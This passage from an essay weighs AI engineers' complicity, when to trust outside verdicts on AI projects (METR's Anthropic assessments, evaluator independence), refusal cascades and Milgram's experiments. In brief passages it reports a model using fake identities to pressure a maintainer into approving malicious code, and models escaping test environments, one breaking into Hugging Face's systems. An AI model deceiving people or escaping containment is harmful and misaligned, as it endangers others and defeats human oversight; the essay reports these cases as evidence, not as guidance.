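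Williams's own objection concerns integrity. People build their lives around certain commitments, and opposing chemical weapons might be one of George's. A utilitarian would have George treat that commitment as one source of satisfaction among many, and drop it whenever other people's plans meant that doing so would produce better results. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity "in the most literal sense", because it cuts him off from the convictions that make his actions his own. He concludes that the utilitarian answer is wrong in George's case.

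Williams does not think integrity always outweighs consequences. In his companion example, a traveller called Jim comes across soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. Their captain offers to release nineteen if Jim shoots the other one himself. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should do it, although he denies that this is obvious. AI engineers who stay because they expect their replacements to be more reckless often believe that the stakes are at least as high as Jim's. But Jim knows what will happen if he refuses, and the villagers are begging him to accept. An engineer has to guess how an unknown replacement would behave and how much it would matter, so her case is closer to George's.

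### "It makes no difference whether or not I do it"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover defended the view that consequences decide such cases, but he thought people applied it too hastily. *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (Glover, 1975) starts with a scientist who admits that his country should not be developing chemical weapons but says someone else will do the work if he doesn't. Glover observes that a hired killer or a police torturer could say the same, since somebody can always be found for those jobs too.

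Glover separates two excuses that are easy to confuse. One is that a single person makes very little difference. He answers it with a story about 100 hungry bandits who raid a village, each stealing one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The bandits feel guilty, so the next week each takes one bean from every plate. Each bandit concludes that he has harmed no one, because no villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but the villagers still lose their whole lunch. Glover's principle of divisibility assigns each bandit his fraction of the total harm, even though nobody could detect his effect on any one victim.

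Thinking of oneself as just one of 5,000 employees is a version of this excuse. If a company creates a 1% chance of an accident that would kill a million people, the expected number of deaths is 10,000. If 5,000 staff contribute equally, each person's share is two deaths, which few people would call negligible.

The other excuse is that someone else would do the same work, so refusing changes nothing. People often reply, "What if everyone did that?" Glover doesn't find this helpful, because the answer depends on how one describes the action. It would be terrible if every biologist worked on chemical weapons. But the scientist proposes to take such a job only when an equally good biologist would otherwise take it, and if everyone did that, there would be no more weapons than before. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) identifies this problem of description as Glover's main reason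 for rejecting the test.

Glover thinks the scientist should consider the side effects of his choice more carefully. If he refuses, he can look for more useful research, while whoever takes the weapons job instead may not care about doing useful work. His colleagues may think a little less of weapons research because he turned it down on principle, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job intending to work slowly, he will have to deceive people every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. Glover admits that, despite these effects, an unknown scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do best to accept.

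Some side effects reinforce themselves. A political party that loses votes looks less likely to win, and so it loses more. Glover calls these processes spirals and warns that people tend to underestimate them. It is usually impossible to predict where a spiral will begin or how fast it will grow, so someone who cares about consequences should take even a possible one into account. A refusal might start a spiral even if it changes nothing by itself.

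Glover is less impressed by integrity. He calls the idea the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that a brave person may be unable to keep lies out of the world but can refuse to take part in them. He replies that moral feelings are sometimes mistaken. An atheist with a religious childhood may feel guilty about staying in bed on Sunday, and loses no integrity by ignoring the feeling. Glover also thinks people can be possessive about their own virtue, and he retells a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* to show how. An angel tries to pull a wicked old woman out of a lake of fire with an onion, the one thing she ever gave away. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them off, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks. The atheist is a poor comparison with George, though, because the atheist's guilt does not survive reflection, and Williams was talking about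 commitments that do.

These arguments lead to different advice for an engineer who expects the company to replace her. On Kutz's view, she is complicit if she stays, whatever her replacement would do. On Lepora and Goodin's, her contribution is at most potentially essential, which reduces her share of the blame without removing it. A utilitarian who considered only the job itself would want her to stay if she were more careful than her replacement. Glover would have her also consider what she could do elsewhere and how her leaving might affect others, so his calculation depends heavily on whether AI companies can replace the people who leave. Williams would let her refuse even if the result were somewhat worse, but perhaps not if it were a disaster.

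### Why private belief is not enough

Suppose every engineer at a company privately agreed with Kutz. They might all still go to work the next day.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri and her co-author Sontuoso write in *Game-theoretic accounts of norms* that people want to follow a social norm only if they expect others to follow it and expect others to think it ought to be followed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* concludes that people's behaviour will match their beliefs about what they should do only if they also expect others to conform.

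An engineer may therefore think that working on a dangerous model is wrong but keep quiet, because nobody on her team has refused and she supposes her colleagues would find a refusal self-righteous. Colleagues who share her doubts then see one more person working normally and become a little more certain that they are alone. Everyone on the team could be making the same mistake about everyone else, a situation social scientists call pluralistic ignorance.

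Some people refuse regardless of what others do, but most find it easier when others refuse too. Silence can also be fragile when it rests on mistaken expectations of others. In *The Grammar of Society*, Bicchieri describes norms as clusters of self-fulfilling expectations and notes that compliance can fall dramatically when those expectations change.

### How one cautious person can stop a hundred

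Sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) shows how sensitive such a group can be. It defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of other people who must act before that person will, which is the point where the benefits of joining in begin to outweigh the drawbacks.

Suppose 100 engineers all have doubts about a project, and each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must refuse before they will. The first engineer's threshold is 0, the second's is 1, the third's is 2, and so on up to 99. The first engineer refuses, which is enough for the second, and the two of them are enough for the third, and so on until all 100 have refused.

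If the engineer with a threshold of 1 were slightly more cautious and had a threshold of 2, the first engineer would still refuse, but the other 99 would stay because nobody would be willing to go second. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51. A manager who saw a single resignation would probably conclude, wrongly, that hardly anyone objected to the project.

Suppose an outside panel then publishes a verdict against the project, which makes refusing a little easier to defend and lowers everyone's threshold by one. Two engineers now need to see only one refusal, so they follow the first. The next needs two and sees three. Each remaining engineer also sees more refusals than needed, so all 100 refuse again.

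The verdict could do this even if it changed no engineer's mind about the question itself. All 100 engineers might have privately reached the panel's conclusion a year earlier, but until the panel published, they could only guess what their colleagues thought. Now they have all read the verdict and know that the others have too. An engineer can bring it up at lunch without seeming eccentric, and can expect some colleagues to think refusal reasonable. A confidential letter to each engineer with the same text would not have had this effect, because none of them would have known that the others had read it.

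McMahan wanted his court to inform people who are unsure, whereas a verdict that helps people coordinate is useful to those who already object and think they are alone. But outside experts can only reveal what they think. An engineer learns something about her colleagues if she knows that they respect the experts or hears how they react. A staff survey or an open letter signed by colleagues would be more direct evidence, and a verdict may help people coordinate most when it prompts something like that. Quiet resignations do little to move people who would act if enough others did, because those people cannot count them.

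The example's outcome also depends on a very small difference in thresholds. If the engineers with thresholds of 1 and 2 had both needed to see three refusals, the same verdict would have left nobody ready to go second. Outsiders can't observe people's thresholds, so they would struggle to predict whether a verdict would lead a whole team to refuse or have no effect. Real groups may be a little more predictable. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that cascades become less sensitive to small differences between groups when individuals behave slightly randomly. An engineer who refuses on a bad day, before her threshold is reached, could provide the refusal that others need to see.

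Macy and Evtushenko also studied collective action that succeeds even though the group has little interest in the outcome. People can join a cascade mainly because others have joined. A wave of refusals after a verdict would therefore be weak evidence that the verdict was right.

### What engineers learn about responsibility

Professional codes formally state what engineers expect from one another. The NSPE code requires them to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" and to act as faithful agents of their employers and clients. The word "paramount" suggests that the public comes first when the two duties conflict. This is close to a norm that engineers share responsibility for what they build, since they cannot fulfill their duty to the public simply by doing what the client wants.

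It works better for unsafe projects than for unjust ones. When the NSPE board looked for earlier defence industry cases to help it with Engineer Z's, it found one about a subcontractor's faulty submissions, one about certifying arms storage rooms and one about a company not performing a test as its contract specified. None depended on whether an engineer should help make weapons at all. The board left that question to conscience. This protects Engineer Z from professional criticism for refusing, but it gives nobody a reason to expect other engineers to refuse.

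The code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large international society for computing professionals, is closer to the work of AI companies. The 2018 version requires members to avoid harm, to make the public good the central concern of their work, and to report signs of possible harm. Software engineers in the United States generally need no licence, so the ACM can expel a member who breaks the code but cannot stop that person from writing software.

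Ferdman and Ratti (2024), in *What Do We Teach to Engineering Students*, argue that rule-based codes encourage people to look for loopholes and to see ethics as something outsiders impose. They prefer to treat a code as a record of what a profession stands for. In Bicchieri's terms, such a record can support the expectation that colleagues think one ought to protect the public. It is much weaker evidence that colleagues will do so when it requires personal sacrifice. In an experiment with software developers, there was little sign that reading the ACM code changed their decisions.

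Engineers form many of these expectations as students. Ferdman and Ratti note that engineering ethics teachers can find it hard to get students to recognise that they have any ethical responsibility. Engineering degrees may make this worse. According to AAC&U's *Why STEM Students Need to Learn Design Refusal*, the sociologist Erin Cech found that students' belief in the importance of public welfare tends to decline during their training. Cech blames a "culture of disengagement" in which engineers regard social questions as irrelevant to technical work. The article's author, an engineer, describes the training as a series of increasingly hard puzzles, each with a correct answer, so that failing to solve one feels like a personal failure. The author recalls that in ten years of training, nobody mentioned that an engineer could decline to solve one.

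The students at Olin College who refused to build the tool for the anti-trafficking charity had not heard this either. One of them, Shreya Chowdhary, has since worked with their adviser, Erhardt Graeff, on ways to teach what they call design refusal. Olin College reports that Graeff became interested after two of his student teams refused projects in the same year. He wants students to recognise when a problem is not just an engineering problem, and to consider that perhaps nobody should build the thing.

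AAC&U acknowledges that refusal goes against industry norms and that teachers don't want their students to lose jobs over it. It points out that Chowdhary's whole team refused together. Each student could see that the others were willing to refuse and thought it right. These are the two expectations Bicchieri describes, and a graduate who joins a company alone has neither.

Refusal can also redirect a project. Chelsea Barabas, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was studying COMPAS, an algorithm that American judges use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The community groups she approached refused to help with more research on removing its bias, because earlier studies had done little for the people it affected. They urged her to study the judges instead, and she changed her research.

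Many engineers learn an opposing norm, that what happens to a product is the customer's business or, for weapons, the government's. This norm has some merit, since the designer of a general-purpose chip cannot foresee every use, and an elected government has a better claim than a group of engineers to decide how a country defends itself. But it is much less convincing when a builder has good reason to expect a particular harmful use, as Kutz's engineer does with the land mines.

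It also assumes that someone else is thinking about how people will use the product. Graeff told AAC&U that he believes companies leave some design decisions to junior staff to protect themselves legally. After a scandal, senior managers can say that the technical team never considered the problem. If the technical team had left such questions to management, nobody considered them. *The Ethical Agency of AI Developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, found that they had some authority to intervene on ethical grounds but often did not realise how many ethical decisions they were making.

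### If everyone is implicated

A norm of implication can also be too broad to give anyone much reason to act. If it covers the pretraining researcher, the payroll clerk, the company's investors and every paying subscriber, the researcher may reasonably ask why she in particular should resign.

Lepora and Goodin reply that complicity is a matter of degree, and that calling someone complicit does not settle how much blame they deserve. With the invented scores above, the pretraining researcher bears 140 times as much blame as the clerk. Both contribute, but it would be absurd to expect the same sacrifice from each. The researcher also cannot excuse herself by pointing to the other contributors, just as one of Glover's bandits could not.

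Degrees of responsibility are harder to turn into a norm, however. People can coordinate only if they roughly know what others expect, and colleagues are unlikely to agree on how responsible each of them is. A simple rule, such as "nobody should work on training this model", would be much easier to share, even if it treated some people too harshly and others too leniently. An outside panel could supply such a rule by naming the kinds of work its verdict covered, much as McMahan considered having his court judge particular missions rather than whole wars.

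## What would make an outside verdict on an AI project worth believing

An engineer who thinks she is responsible for what she builds still has to decide whether to believe a panel that condemns it. The panel's judges should understand the subject, have access to the relevant facts and gain nothing from the outcome. They should say beforehand what would count as unsafe or unjust, and publish their reasons afterwards. It helps if they have been right before, and they have to give their verdict while the engineer still has work she can refuse. McMahan designed his court to judge wars under roughly these conditions. No organisation meets all of them for AI projects, though several meet some.

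### What existing bodies rule on

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio (2026) chaired, has the widest official backing. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the content. The report summarises the evidence on what general AI systems can do and what risks they pose, but endorses no policy. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may act too late. An engineer deciding whether to resign faces the same problem. According to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio thinks AI's abilities are advancing much faster than ways of managing the risks, and that it is now up to policymakers to respond.

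The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts grade companies. In the July 2025 edition Anthropic had the best overall grade, a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. These grades could help an engineer choose between employers, but not judge whether the model she is working on should exist.

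The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm. The institute is not a regulator, so a bad result does not stop a release.

Open letters ask for more. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signatories condemned a kind of project but did not say which company's work fell under the ban. In October 2026 more than 400 scientists signed a narrower letter after AI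 models had broken out of their test environments. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026) reports that they want an international body to set standards for containing models and to record every failure in reports that would eventually become public.

None of these bodies or letters says that a named project should stop or that staff should not work on it. Bengio's letter to staff asks them to leave, but it addresses all the frontier companies at once. An engineer who wants a verdict on her own project has to infer one from documents written for governments and the public.

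### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, the non-profit evaluator that Benton joined, has had the kind of access a court would need. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

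METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. An index that combines many benchmarks into one score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, and METR's 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team did not all agree on the main conclusion.

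Readers cannot check much of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. But METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another competent team might have read it differently.

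The redactions matter most to people who do not already trust METR. They would normally examine the reasoning instead of taking the conclusion on trust, but most of what would persuade them has been redacted.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and technology, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material but did not prevent the company from showing it to a committee. If Anthropic agreed, the committee's own experts could check METR's reading. The public would still have to trust the result without seeing the material, but would be relying on two groups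 instead of one.

Anthropic's engineers may be better placed than Parliament to judge METR's conclusion, because some of them work with the data that the company redacted and can compare the conclusion with what they have seen. Engineers at OpenAI or Google DeepMind cannot make that comparison, although they may want to know whether the same thing is happening at their own companies.

METR's access was also limited in ways unrelated to publication. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. An engineer who stays because she thinks the company invests heavily in safety would have found that check especially useful. Brinsa adds that METR worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

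Even limited access can reveal a lot. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version, in which the company said the overall effect plausibly exceeded that factor. One of the company's indicators implied 1.97. The public sentence may have been Anthropic's best guess, but it conveyed more confidence than the company had.

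### Whose standard, and how soon

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An engineer could quote the first finding to justify staying or the second to justify leaving.

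Anthropic had set that threshold itself. Defendants in a criminal court do not write the law, and McMahan wanted experts to write his court's code without the consent of governments. Outside evaluators of AI projects often have little choice but to test a company against its own rules, because there is no agreed definition of an unacceptable project. An engineer can therefore believe everything METR says about the threshold and still think Anthropic put it in the wrong place.

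In his speech to the UN Security Council, Bengio proposed a stricter standard, under which developers must show independent experts that a system is safe both to train and to deploy. That would put the burden of proof on them, as one workshop participant had wanted McMahan's court to put it on governments going to war. Verdicts would also be much easier to reach, since the experts could reject a project just because the evidence of its safety was poor.

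In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that the evidence in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk of the model automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low, because other evidence had appeared since the model's release. The report as first written would therefore have failed Bengio's standard, although it passed a standard that asks only whether the model is dangerous.

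That review is also a good example of giving reasons publicly. A reader who has never heard of METR can follow the complaint about the missing answer and see that it is fair. Anthropic's engineers could check it against the survey itself.

Evaluators also have trouble keeping up with new models. METR published its judgment of the July models on 5 November, almost four months later. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, and those models may help to build their successors, so a careful review can easily describe a system that the staff have already replaced. Annual reports are even slower. The February 2026 edition of Bengio's report came out too early to cover that summer's escapes from test environments.

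Having evaluators permanently inside the companies might shorten the delay. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can still require some redactions. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If a second team can run the same test, readers can rely less on the first team's reputation.

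### How independent the evaluators are

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says an evaluator should know how to assess frontier models, hold no shares in the company, and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no payment from Anthropic but accepts free tokens, the units in which AI companies sell model use. METR says it mostly used them for data analysis.

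SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. By METR's own account, some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and some of those employees work in the same shared research centre as METR. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to step aside. SE Gyges also argues that the tokens are worth a lot of money and that about 35 people cannot keep watch over a company of thousands. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors have legal authority, whereas Anthropic can ask METR to leave.

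The last point seems the most serious. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator in that position could become less useful without lying, by choosing the milder of two defensible wordings each time. Still, METR has published things that Anthropic would probably have preferred not to read, including that the company's evidence was inadequate and that it had removed most of the best evidence from a report. This suggests that the pressure has not silenced METR, but outsiders cannot tell whether it has softened what METR publishes.

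SE Gyges's argument about staffing is weaker when applied to refusal, because a panel judging one project needs only enough people to answer one question, while a regulator has to watch everything a company does. METR produced a useful answer about acceleration with fewer than three full-time staff.

Reviewers who are both expert and independent are hard to find in this field. Few people understand how companies train the largest models, and most of them have worked at those companies or know people who do. During the Anthropic assessment, the company offered a job to a member of METR's team, who turned it down. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague who had no such conflict to review that person's work. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave a panel that companies could easily mislead.

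One partial remedy is to assess several companies together. This makes the evaluator less dependent on any one of them, although they may all dislike the same conclusion. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR test internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared but had no control over the rest of the text.

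Critics of the companies also have commitments. The Future of Life Institute makes no money from AI models, but it has campaigned since 2023 for a pause in developing the most powerful ones. It chose the categories in its Safety Index and organised the 2025 statement. An engineer might reasonably trust its facts but expect it to grade harshly.

### What nine judges are worth

Suppose the nine independent judges from the earlier example about wars vote on whether an AI project is unsafe, and each is right 70% of the time whether it is safe or not. The majority is right whenever at least five of them are, and the chance of that is

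P(5 or more right) = Σ C(9,k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(9−k), for k from 5 to 9
= 0.172 + 0.267 + 0.267 + 0.156 + 0.040 ≈ 0.90

The majority is therefore right about 90% of the time, though each judge is wrong almost one time in three.

An engineer who knows how the votes split can be more precise. Say she starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the project is unsafe, which is odds of 1 to 4. A judge is 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, times as likely to vote "unsafe" when the project is unsafe as when it is safe. Each "unsafe" vote therefore multiplies her odds by 7/3, and each "safe" vote divides them by the same amount:

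new odds = 1/4 × (7/3)^(unsafe votes − safe votes)

| Vote for "unsafe" | Odds multiplied by | Her new estimate that it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 2,050 | 99.8% |
| 8–1 | 377 | 98.9% |
| 7–2 | 69 | 94.5% |
| 6–3 | 12.7 | 76% |
| 5–4 | 2.3 | 37% |

In the last row, the panel rules by five votes to four that the project is unsafe, yet she should still think it is probably safe. She began with considerable doubt that it was unsafe, and eight of the nine votes cancel out, which leaves her with the evidence of only one vote.

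Now suppose the nine judges all repeated the conclusion of one report, which is right 70% of the time, without looking at the project themselves. Their nine votes contain only one judgment, so a 9–0 verdict multiplies her odds by 7/3 and raises her estimate to just 37%.

She will rarely know which kind of panel she is dealing with, and a small suspicion makes a large difference. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the judges all copied one source and a 90% chance that they were independent, a 9–0 verdict has these probabilities:

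- if the project is unsafe: 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.7^9 ≈ 0.106
- if the project is safe: 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.3^9 ≈ 0.030

The ratio is about 3.5, which raises her estimate from 20% to only 47%. Even if she suspected only a 1% chance of copying, her estimate would rise only to about 80%. Nine independent judges of this quality would all condemn an unsafe project only 4% of the time, while judges who copy always agree, so a unanimous verdict suggests that they may have copied. In this simple model, a 7–2 vote is better evidence than 9–0, because judges who were all copying could not have split.

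Real experts are somewhere between these extremes, but AI experts have many reasons to make the same mistakes. Most facts about frontier models come from the few companies that build them. Few outsiders have seen internal data, so many other people will rely on METR's view of how fast AI is speeding up research. The same people also keep appearing. Bengio chaired the international report, addressed the Security Council, wrote to the companies' staff, and signed both the 2025 statement and the 2026 letter, so an engineer who treated these as five separate warnings would be counting his opinion five times.

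If 400 people sign a letter, that shows that a substantial number of qualified people hold its view, which is useful to an engineer who thought only cranks did. It doesn't show how many disagree, because people who disagree don't sign and nobody publishes how many declined.

A panel could reduce the problem by having its members write down their opinions before they confer, and by giving some of them different evidence to examine. It should also include people who have been sceptical of earlier warnings, because the engineer would learn nothing from the vote if every member was certain to vote "unsafe" whatever the evidence.

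### When the experts disagree

Such a panel might well split. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly bad, at 5%. Between 38% and 51% put it at 10% or more, depending on how the question was worded. Most of the researchers they contacted did not answer, and few of those who did probably had a detailed basis for their estimate. The survey makes it hard to claim that serious researchers dismiss the danger, but it is not evidence that a particular model is unsafe.

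Some prominent experts do dismiss it. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who have both signed several warnings. LeCun has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and that engineers will be able to build goals and limits into whatever replaces these models. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread through society gradually, as electricity did, leaving time to manage it with ordinary safety methods.

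In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, which is evidence against any view that present models are too limited to do damage unprompted. It does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's view. After the escapes, the 400 scientists asked for containment standards and incident reports, which are fairly ordinary safety methods.

Knowledge of AI may not be the right expertise for predicting catastrophes, either. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. The institute later checked some of their shorter-range predictions, including whether AI would reach gold-medal performance at the International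 Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. AI achieved it in July 2025. The experts were less wrong about the speed of progress, but this doesn't prove that they are right about extinction. Scoring near-term forecasts would at least let a panel build some track record without waiting for a disaster.

Part of the disagreement is about values rather than AI. Two researchers who both put the risk at 5% can disagree about whether a company may impose it on everyone else in the hope of curing diseases, and training in machine learning gives neither of them authority on that question. Such training helps even less in judging whether a project is unjust, for instance whether a government should have a particular surveillance tool. The scientists' letter of October 2026 avoided this problem by keeping to containment and incident reporting,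 which its signatories understood.

To go further, a panel would need people who have thought carefully about justice and risk, just as McMahan's court would have included philosophers and lawyers. It should also publish separate findings on how likely the harm is and on whether that makes the project wrong. An engineer has good reason to defer to specialists on how likely a safeguard is to fail. She has less reason to accept a moral conclusion just because a philosopher reached it, but she can read the argument and decide whether it convinces her.

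### More reliable than the company

McMahan's reply about secret information was that his court needed only to be more reliable than governments and individuals. That reply has some force for AI too, because a company's assurances about its own project contain so little information. Suppose, with invented figures, that an engineer thinks there is a 20% chance a project is unsafe, and that the company calls its project safe 95% of the time when it is safe and 80% of the time when it isn't. The company's assurance would lower the engineer's estimate only to about 17%. If a single outside judge who was right 70% of the time said "unsafe" instead, the estimate would rise from 20% to about 37%.

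By the same figures, the company would admit to danger 20% of the time when the project was unsafe and 5% of the time when it was safe. An admission would therefore be four times as likely if the danger was real, and would raise her estimate to 50%, higher than the outside judge could raise it. For the same reason, Anthropic's statement that it broadly agrees with METR about the acceleration is some evidence for it. The evidence is weaker if companies benefit from seeming powerful, and Bengio told the Security Council that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt.

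However, being better than the company at admitting danger is a low standard. A judge who was right 55% of the time would condemn more than half of unsafe projects, while the company would admit to only a fifth of them. Yet that judge's "unsafe" vote would raise the engineer's estimate of the chance that the project is unsafe only from 20% to 23%, and few people would give up a career over that.

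An engineer who tests a model's safeguards every day may judge them better than any panel working from documents. But she may never have seen the training plans for the next model or learned how the company divides its computing power. An outside evaluator could know more than she does about those matters if the company gave it access to the whole organization.

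## Experiments and surveys on what makes people refuse

Even if an engineer believes a panel's verdict, acting on it means refusing work that her employer expects of her. The best-known experiments on whether people can refuse what is expected of them took place in 1961 and 1962, when Yale psychologist Stanley Milgram told members of the public to give a stranger electric shocks. Later researchers gave software developers imaginary dilemmas, tracked what they did after a real scandal, and asked them what they would refuse to build.

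### When authorities disagree or colleagues walk out

Milgram's volunteers thought they were helping with a study of memory. Each volunteer was a "teacher" who tested a "learner" in the next room and was told to shock him for every mistake, starting at 15 volts and rising in steps of 15 to 450. The learner was an actor who received no shocks. As Milgram describes in *Obedience to Authority*, the learner grunted at 75 volts, demanded to leave at 150 and screamed at 285. If a volunteer hesitated, an experimenter told him to continue, but the experimenter had no power to punish a refusal. In the first experiment, published as *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963), 26 of 40 volunteers continued to 450 volts.

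Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment in all. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, brought the results together. Five versions matter most here:

| Version | Volunteers who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Baseline: one experimenter, learner audible from the next room | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Two experimenters disagree about whether to go on | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Two experimenters, one of whom takes the learner's place | 13 of 20 (65%) |
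| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| A fellow teacher gives the shocks while the volunteer reads out the words | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |

The version with two disagreeing experimenters is the closest to an outside verdict, because one expert told the volunteer to go on and another told him to stop. Most volunteers acted on the competing judgment. With only 20 volunteers, the true rate of obedience could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 42%, but even 42% is well below the baseline. Haslam and colleagues took the obedience figure from the second part of the session, because the first part ended at 150 volts and didn't give everyone a chance to refuse.

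Whichever experimenter these volunteers listened to, they were obeying somebody in charge. Most engineers lack that advantage, because an outside panel has no position in the company and an engineer who follows its advice to refuse is defying her manager. The panel's expertise may not be enough to make up for that. When one of the two experimenters took the learner's place, he knew as much about the study as before, yet 13 of 20 volunteers shocked him up to 450 volts. In another version, the experimenter called a halt while the learner insisted on continuing, and all 20 volunteers stopped.

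Refusals by colleagues had at least as large an effect. Milgram hired two actors to pose as fellow teachers, and both refused to continue. The experimenter then urged the real volunteer to continue alone, and only 4 of 40 went to the end. Milgram published this result separately, as *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure* (1965). In the baseline, 37.5% of people refused with nobody to follow, while 90% refused after seeing two others do so. In Granovetter's terms, roughly half of the volunteers seem to have had a threshold of one or two. This is direct evidence for the step from disapproving to refusing, and it suggests that an outside verdict might have most of its effect by persuading the first two people on a team.

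Even one dissenter can make people less likely to conform. The psychologist Solomon Asch, who influenced Milgram, asked people to judge the length of lines after hearing others give plainly wrong answers. According to Scientific American, people often went along with the group, but they did so only about a quarter as often when one other person gave the right answer. Asch's participants risked only embarrassment, so an engineer who could lose their income might need more than one ally.

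The last row of the table is discouraging for large companies. Almost all the volunteers kept helping when another person pressed the switch, even though they could hear the screams. Most people at an AI company are in a similar position, since they write one component or run one test and somebody else decides to release the model.

All these results come from laboratory sessions with strangers, and archival researchers have since found troubling discrepancies between Milgram's published accounts and what happened in his sessions. Refusing should have been easier for Milgram's volunteers than for engineers in one respect, because they could leave without harming their careers. But they had only moments to decide, whereas an engineer can think about a verdict for weeks and discuss it with friends.

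### Obedience or belief in the cause

Milgram thought that people who obey stop seeing themselves as responsible for what they do. Volunteers who were asked afterwards why they had continued typically said they were just doing what they had been told. They also became absorbed in the task, reading the word pairs with great care and leaving the experimenter to judge whether the experiment was morally right.

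One volunteer, whom Milgram calls Mr. Gino, became convinced that the learner had died but kept giving shocks up to 450 volts. He explained that "Yale knows what's going on" and that if Yale approved, so did he. An engineer who assumes that senior managers have seen all the evidence and thought it through reasons in much the same way.

The psychologist Stephen Reicher and two colleagues later argued instead that the volunteers were willing followers who identified with the experimenter and believed they were contributing to worthwhile science. Haslam and colleagues report that Reicher's team tested this by asking social psychologists and students to rate how strongly a volunteer would identify with the experimenter and with the learner in 15 versions of Milgram's experiment. The team then compared the ratings with the actual results and found that obedience was higher in the versions where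 the raters expected people to identify with the experimenter.

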